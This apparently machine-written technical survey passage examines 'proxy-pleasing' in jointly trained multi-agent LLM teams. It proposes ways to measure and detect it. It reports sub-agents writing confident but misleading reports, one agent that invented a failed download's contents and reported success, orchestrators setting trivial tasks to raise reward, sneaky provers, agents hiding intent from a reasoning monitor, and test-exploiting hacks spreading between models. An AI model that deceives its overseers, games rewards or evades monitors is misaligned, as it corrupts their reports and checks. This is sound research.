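| Free-riding | An agent contributes little and shares the reward | No |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores messages | Yes, if the judge acts for another level |
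| Tool-spam | Agents make redundant calls because successful calls earn reward | No, since the tools supply the score |
| Verifier collusion | A verifier and the agent it checks drift together until the score is uninformative | Yes, if the verifier is part of the team |

According to Zhang, verifier collusion arises when the verifier comes from the same family of models as the agent. Most remedies in the survey only detect the drift. One exception, CriticLean, trains its critic against a program that checks formal proofs.

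### Three conditions

Training produces proxy-pleasing only under three conditions:

1. One level's score enters another level's update.
2. The score can diverge from the real contribution.
3. Training can find the divergence.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. If a sub-agent writes a misleading report in one run out of a thousand, about 0.8% of groups of eight runs contain at least one. If it does so in one run out of ten, 57% of groups do, and training can often compare a misleading report with an honest one.

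### A report that reads well but misleads

In the bus team, the sub-agent for routes can report only that the range exceeds the longest run by 60 kilometres, or it can add that it found no figures for winter. Suppose its judge prefers the first, more confident version.

Whether that preference reaches the sub-agent's weights depends on the training method. Moonshot's swarm keeps its sub-agents frozen, so their weights can't change. A reward based only on the team's answer doesn't include the preference. The preference can reach the weights in M-GRPO, where a judge's score makes up half of the sub-agent's reward, and in Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) when a judge model supplies the verdicts.

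Delegation makes the second condition likely. The orchestrator leaves reading the brochure to the sub-agent, so it can't see what the report left out. Giving the judge more information reduces this problem. In LEAD-RL, for instance, the contribution judge also reads excerpts of what the sub-agent's tools returned.

Current models produce misleading reports even without team training, which makes the third condition plausible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents in environments with deliberate faults, such as an unavailable file, and found deceptive reporting pervasive across all of them. When a download failed, one agent invented the file's contents, saved them and reported success. These agents reported to a user, not an orchestrator, and the experiment doesn't show whether joint training would make the deception worse.

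Other evidence comes from training a single model. Wen and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more correct. A sub-agent trained on an orchestrator's approval is in much the same position, except that its feedback comes from a model instead of people. It is reasonable to expect the same effect, but these studies didn't test for it in a team.

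### A task that is easy to pass

An orchestrator can also raise a score by choosing work that its sub-agents are sure to complete. For example, it could ask a sub-agent how many buses the town owns instead of how the buses cope with winter. The sub-agent finds the right number and passes.

The first condition holds whenever the sub-agents' success counts towards the orchestrator's reward, as it does with RAO's delegation bonus. The second holds even with a perfect judge of sub-tasks. The judge is right that the sub-agent succeeded, because it did count the buses, but that success is a misleading measure of how well the orchestrator delegated.

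When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the orchestrator for the number of child agents that succeeded, it began creating more and more easy, unnecessary tasks. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of a jointly trained team optimizing a proxy instead of the real goal, though it came from a deliberately crude version of the bonus.

### When a checked final answer corrects the problem

The obvious objection is that both habits should disappear if somebody checks the final answer. A misleading report leads to bad recommendations, which score zero, so training discourages whatever led to them.

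The objection holds if the penalty outweighs the gain. Suppose an agent's reward gives weight $w_o$ to the correctness of the final answer and weight $w_s$ to the score from the other level. A behaviour that raises that score by $\Delta s$ and lowers the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta p$ is worse for the agent only if

$$w_o\,\Delta p > w_s\,\Delta s$$

M-GRPO gives the team's success a weight of 0.4 and the judge's score a weight of 0.5. If the judge scores the confident report 0.2 higher than the cautious one, the confident report gains 0.10 in reward. Training discourages it only if it lowers the team's chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. If missing winter figures spoil only one recommendation in ten, the confident report loses 0.04, so training still favours it.

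With $w_s$ at zero, any harm to the final answer lowers the agent's reward, though by the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a 10-point difference may take about 400 runs. At the other extreme, $w_o$ is zero for every sub-agent in RAO, because their local rewards leave out the team's result. The orchestrator may learn to ask for sources or to stop delegating such questions, but the sub-agent's updates don't depend on whether its report misled anyone.

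Trivial sub-tasks often don't make the answer worse. In those cases $\Delta p$ is zero, and any positive weight on the sub-agents' success favours assigning them. Setting RAO's delegation bonus to zero prevents this because it removes the first condition.

The objection also depends on the final check being sound. The council's recommendation has no answer key, so a judge model would have to assess it, and a report that misleads the orchestrator could also mislead the judge.

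### Rubrics fixed before the sub-agent starts

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* tries to keep the judge reliable while the team trains, even though the same model plans, solves and judges. Its method, SERA, builds on RAO but replaces the pass-or-fail score for each sub-task with a graded one that the model itself produces.

When a parent delegates, it also writes a rubric of weighted criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The rubric then stays fixed, so nobody can fit it to what the child turns out to do. After the child finishes, a separate call to the same model decides whether the child completed the task at all ($g$, either 0 or 1) and scores each criterion between 0 and 1. The child's reward is

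$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ its score. Suppose the parent in the bus team gives a weight of 0.5 to finding the range on winter hills, 0.3 to comparing it with the longest run, and 0.2 to naming the sources. A report that does everything except find the winter range earns 0.5.

Fixing the rubric in advance doesn't help if the parent has already left out part of the question. A parent that left the winter out of its instruction would probably leave it out of the rubric too, and the brochure's figure would earn full marks. The model that applies the rubric also changes with every update, so a child could still learn to tailor its answers to that model even though the criteria stay the same.

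### Training the rubric on verified outcomes

SERA also trains the model to write better rubrics. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* argues that rewarding a rubric by the result of the whole task, the most obvious choice, could lead to co-adaptation. The model uses the same weights to write the rubric and do the work, so if both were trained on that result, they could adapt to each other, raising rubric scores without improving quality.

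The argument is plausible but indirect. A program checks the result of the whole task, and leniency in a rubric can't by itself improve that result. Training on the result would reinforce every rubric in a successful tree, lenient or strict, so little would correct a drift towards leniency. Rewarding a rubric whenever the child scored well on it would encourage co-adaptation much more directly. The paper reports no experiment that trains rubrics with either reward, so it doesn't show that co-adaptation happens.

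Wang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which developers improve an evaluator, the model adapts to it, and some shared blind spots remain. Their clearest example comes from Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read a coding agent's reasoning and catch reward hacking. When they used the monitor's findings in training, models could learn to keep their intent out of their reasoning while still exploiting the tests. The agent adapted but the monitor did not, so this is evidence for only one half of co-adaptation.

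SERA avoids the problem by comparing several attempts at the same sub-task. At each delegation in a rubric-training update, it copies the state of the environment and runs the sub-task eight times. A program or an outside judge decides which attempts succeeded. The rubric should score every success above every failure. For each pair of attempts with different outcomes, the loss measures how far the rubric falls short:

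$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})\bigr)$$

Here $s_{\text{better}}$ is the rubric score of the attempt with the better verified outcome, $s_{\text{worse}}$ is the score of the attempt with the worse one, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. The rubric's reward is the negative of the average loss over all such pairs.

Suppose the margin is 0.1. If the rubric gives a success 0.6 and a failure 0.8, the loss for the pair is $0.1 - (0.6 - 0.8) = 0.3$. If it gives the success 0.8 and the failure 0.6, the loss is zero. If it gives both 0.9, the loss is 0.1, so a rubric that gives everything the same high score is still penalized.

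But the loss constrains only the order of the scores and the gap between them, not their level. A rubric that gives the success 1.0 and the failure 0.9 has zero loss, although the failure earns nearly full reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages would be +0.5 and +0.4. Training would still favour success over many runs, but the difference would be a tenth of the difference under an exact verdict. The check that the child completed its task can prevent this by setting a failure's score to zero, as long as the model detects the failure.

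Training skips any sub-task on which all eight attempts succeed or all fail, because there is no pair of successful and failed attempts to compare. It therefore never corrects a rubric for a trivial sub-task.

### A reward for covering the task

SERA's other addition rewards the way a parent splits its task. The leaves of an execution tree are the nodes without children, which do the work that nobody delegates further. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns the share of leaves beneath it:

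$$r_e = R\,\frac{|L(e)|}{|L(T)|}$$

where $R$ is the result of the whole task, $L(e)$ is the set of leaves under delegation $e$, and $L(T)$ is the set of all leaves in the tree. The bus team has four leaves. Delegating the routes covers two of them and earns 0.5, while delegating the costs earns 0.25.

The formula can favor passing the entire question to one child over dividing it sensibly. When one child gets the entire question, every leaf lies beneath that delegation, so it earns the full reward of 1, however little the orchestrator did. Suppose four trees all succeed. One passes the whole question to a single child, and the other three divide it evenly among three children, so each of their delegations earns 0.33. SERA subtracts the average reward for the other trees, which gives the delegation of the whole question an advantage of +0.67 and each delegation in the sensible divisions an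 advantage of −0.22.

The paper claims that trivial hand-offs score near zero. This is true when a parent hands over a small task in a large tree, but not when it hands over everything, a case the paper doesn't address. Only two in every twenty updates use the coverage reward, and the others still depend on doing the work, which may limit this behavior. The reported results don't show how often a parent had only one child, so the problem has so far been inferred only from how the reward is calculated.

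### Results with trained and untrained rubrics

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct in two simulated environments, the crafting game from RAO and TextWorld-Sync. TextWorld-Sync is a cooking game in which agents share one kitchen and may have to wait for a door to open or compete for the only knife. A program checked whether each whole task succeeded. The table gives average success rates in per cent over three training runs.

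| System | Reward for sub-tasks | Crafting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | Outside verdict | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| RAO plus rubric training | Outside verdict | 72.5 | 45.6 |
| Untrained rubrics | Model's own rubric | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Trained rubrics | Model's own rubric | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics plus coverage reward | Model's own rubric | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Untrained rubrics raised RAO's score by 3.3 points in the crafting game and lowered it by 0.8 in the kitchen. Training the rubrics then added 2.6 points in the crafting game and 9.2 in the kitchen. So, at least in the kitchen, a graded score is not much use unless something ties it to real success.

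*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* attributes the gains to shared weights, claiming that learning to judge sub-tasks improves the ability to solve them. The system in the second row of the table also learned to write rubrics but didn't use them as rewards, and in the kitchen it ended 6.3 points below RAO. This result is evidence against the strong form of the claim, since the better reward seems to matter more than the practice at judging.

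The coverage reward made little difference in the crafting game. In the kitchen, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9% but lowered success on medium tasks from 92.6% to 85.0%. The gain on the hardest tasks suggests that parents had not mainly learned to pass the whole task down, though it doesn't rule this out in some trees.

In the crafting game, the team reached 74.8% when the small model used its own trained rubrics, and 73.1% when Kimi, a much stronger model, wrote and applied the rubrics without rubric training. The small model's lead is uncertain, because each setup had three runs and the standard deviations were above 1. With one general rubric for all sub-tasks, the team reached only 67.8%.

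The most relevant test for co-adaptation added a reward for rubrics that spread their scores widely, and success fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Reversing a rubric's ranking of the attempts leaves the spread unchanged, so this reward doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right. The test suggests that a badly grounded reward for the judge can damage the whole team, but it doesn't show scores rising while quality stayed flat.

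In the kitchen, SERA called the outside judge about 36,000 times, compared with RAO's 148,000, but took 24 hours to train instead of 13. The judge is itself a language model, so the "verified" outcomes there are another proxy. The paper acknowledges that scores could drift from real success because one model both writes and applies the rubrics, and that sparser or noisier verification is untested.

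### Prover-verifier training

The idea of training an agent and its judge against each other is older than these teams. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied a related problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only for correct answers to school mathematics, its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately.

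Their remedy used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to estimate whether each solution was correct. The prover was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong but convincing ones in its sneaky role. After each round they retrained the verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, using the known answers as labels. If the verifier had rated a sneaky solution as correct, it would be trained on similar ones, labeled as wrong, in the next round.

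Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find a wrong solution that convinced the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at roughly 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax.

One variant removed the roles and rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone. This meets all three conditions for proxy-pleasing if one treats the prover as a sub-agent and the verifier as its orchestrator. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to satisfy the verifier. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally delayed the collapse in the next round, but Kirchner and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. (That comparison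 came from a pilot study with design flaws.)

Small verifiers, with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

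This is a concern for teams in which one set of weights fills every position, because the judge is then as similar to the agent as possible. SERA's results suggest otherwise, since its model trained well on its own scores. But its scorer could also see the final state of the game, which shows whether an item is in the inventory, whereas a web search leaves no such state to check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggests that the legibility tax is avoidable. Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a verifier without changing the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the older method. The models were small, and the older method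 may have been hurt by having no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A team could divide its work in the same way, with one sub-agent learning to find things out and another learning to write reports without changing the findings. Pressure from the orchestrator would then affect the wording more than the research. But both methods need known answers during training, and the council's question has none.

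### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

So far the pressure has come from weight updates. Hu and colleagues studied whether a bad habit that one agent learned in training can spread to agents that never trained with it.

Hu and colleagues first gave small coding models synthetic documents describing the test environment, then trained them by reinforcement learning on a test program that a submission could pass without solving the task. A stricter evaluator, used only for auditing, ran the solution separately. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known way of manipulating the test, passed the ordinary evaluator and failed the strict one. They then used two of the trained models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as sources.

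In the tests through code, another model received up to ten of a source's passing submissions for other tasks, then wrote a solution to a new task. In the tests through plans, the source wrote a plan, another model wrote the code, and both could revise their work after feedback from the evaluator. The table shows the rates with the Qwen source, which are percentages of submissions under code and percentages of problems with at least one confirmed hack under plans.

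| Receiving model | Through code, ten examples | Through plans, with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 40.9 |

Much stronger models copied a habit from a small one. With an untrained planner, the rates were between zero and 1%, so the trained planner's plans caused the difference. The Gemma source had much less influence, with rates of at most 28% through code and about 6% through plans. Sources trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost none of the habit.

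A model that rarely copies the hack on its first attempt may still copy it later. GPT-5.5 almost never copied it at first, but with the Qwen source, it did so in up to 25% of the cases where it had failed and received feedback. The hack also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and their test results, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

It could outlast the source, too. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing submissions. Let $k$ be the number of examples an agent sees, $\theta_1$ the chance that it adopts the hack when exactly one example contains it, and $u_0$ its chance of solving the task when none does. While hacks are rare, their share among passing submissions changes at each step by a factor of about

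$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

With five examples and a 5% chance of adoption, the factor is 0.5 if the agent solves half the tasks, and the hack dies out. If the agent solves only a fifth of them, the factor is 1.25 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In the experiments, hacks grew more common in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks. Comments defending the hack also became more frequent and more persuasive.

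The habit also affected orchestrators. When choosing among four coders by past results, several assigned more work to the hacking agent than to its untrained counterpart. When a separate model combined the four coders' submissions, the hack could reach the final answer if no honest coder had passed the test, but it almost never did if one had. A separate verifier blocked most hacks, though it also rejected some genuine solutions, and most verifiers let more hacks through when shown that the test had passed.

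The sources trained alone against a test program, and the other agents copied them without any change to their own weights, so this is not proxy-pleasing in the strict sense. The study still weakens two defences. Freezing an agent stops training from teaching it a habit, but the agent can still copy one from a plan or a teammate's code. Checking the final answer offers no protection against a habit that exploits the check itself. The orchestrators' choices also show how proxy-pleasing could start. If an agent earned reward each time an orchestrator selected it, the first condition would hold, and the hacking agent would already have an advantage.

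### Measuring the gap between scores and results

The evidence for proxy-pleasing is partial. Kirchner and colleagues observed a judge's score diverging from the truth under training, but in a pair of models rather than a working team. Gandhi and colleagues observed an orchestrator creating more easy tasks when it was trained with a crude bonus. Researchers have argued, but not yet observed, that sub-agents in a jointly trained team learn to mislead their orchestrator, and that a rubric and a solver with shared weights inflate each other.

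Researchers could test both by recording two numbers for each sub-task during training: the score $s_i$ that enters the update, and a verified outcome $y_i$ that does not. At training step $t$, the average gap over $n$ sub-tasks is

$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)$$

If the gap $G_t$ grows while the verified outcomes stay flat, the scores are improving without any improvement in the work. The sub-tasks should come from a fixed set, because an orchestrator's own tasks change as it learns. A control team should record the same scores but train only on the final answer. If the gap also grows in the control team, the pressure between levels isn't the cause.

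A growing gap could come from the sub-agent, the judge or both. To find out which, researchers can save copies of each at different points in training, then have the early judge score late reports and the late judge score early ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reports from the start | Reports from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the early judge | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Score from the late judge | 0.65 | 0.90 |
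| Verified success | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The early judge scores the late reports 0.20 higher than the early ones, but success rises by only 0.02, so the sub-agent has learned to raise its score without completing many more tasks. The late judge scores the early reports 0.05 higher than the early judge did, so it has become more lenient. Together these effects account for 0.25 of the total rise of 0.30. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the late judge scores the late reports, which is consistent with co-adaptation.

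SERA already produces most of the data needed to plot $G_t$. In a rubric-training update, every delegation yields eight attempts, each with a rubric score and a verified outcome, so a first plot would need no further runs. For web research, people or a much stronger model would have to check a sample of reports against their sources.

This measure would miss an orchestrator that sets trivial tasks, because the sub-agents do complete them and the gap between the score and the verified outcome is zero. To detect this, researchers would have to return to the point of a delegation, continue the run with and without it, and compare how often the whole task succeeds. If sub-agents pass more and more of their tasks while those tasks make less and less difference to the result, the orchestrator is choosing tasks to raise the score. In a simulated kitchen, this comparison requires only computing time,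 since researchers can reset the environment to any earlier state. On the live web, pages change between runs, so the two continuations may differ for reasons unrelated to the delegation.
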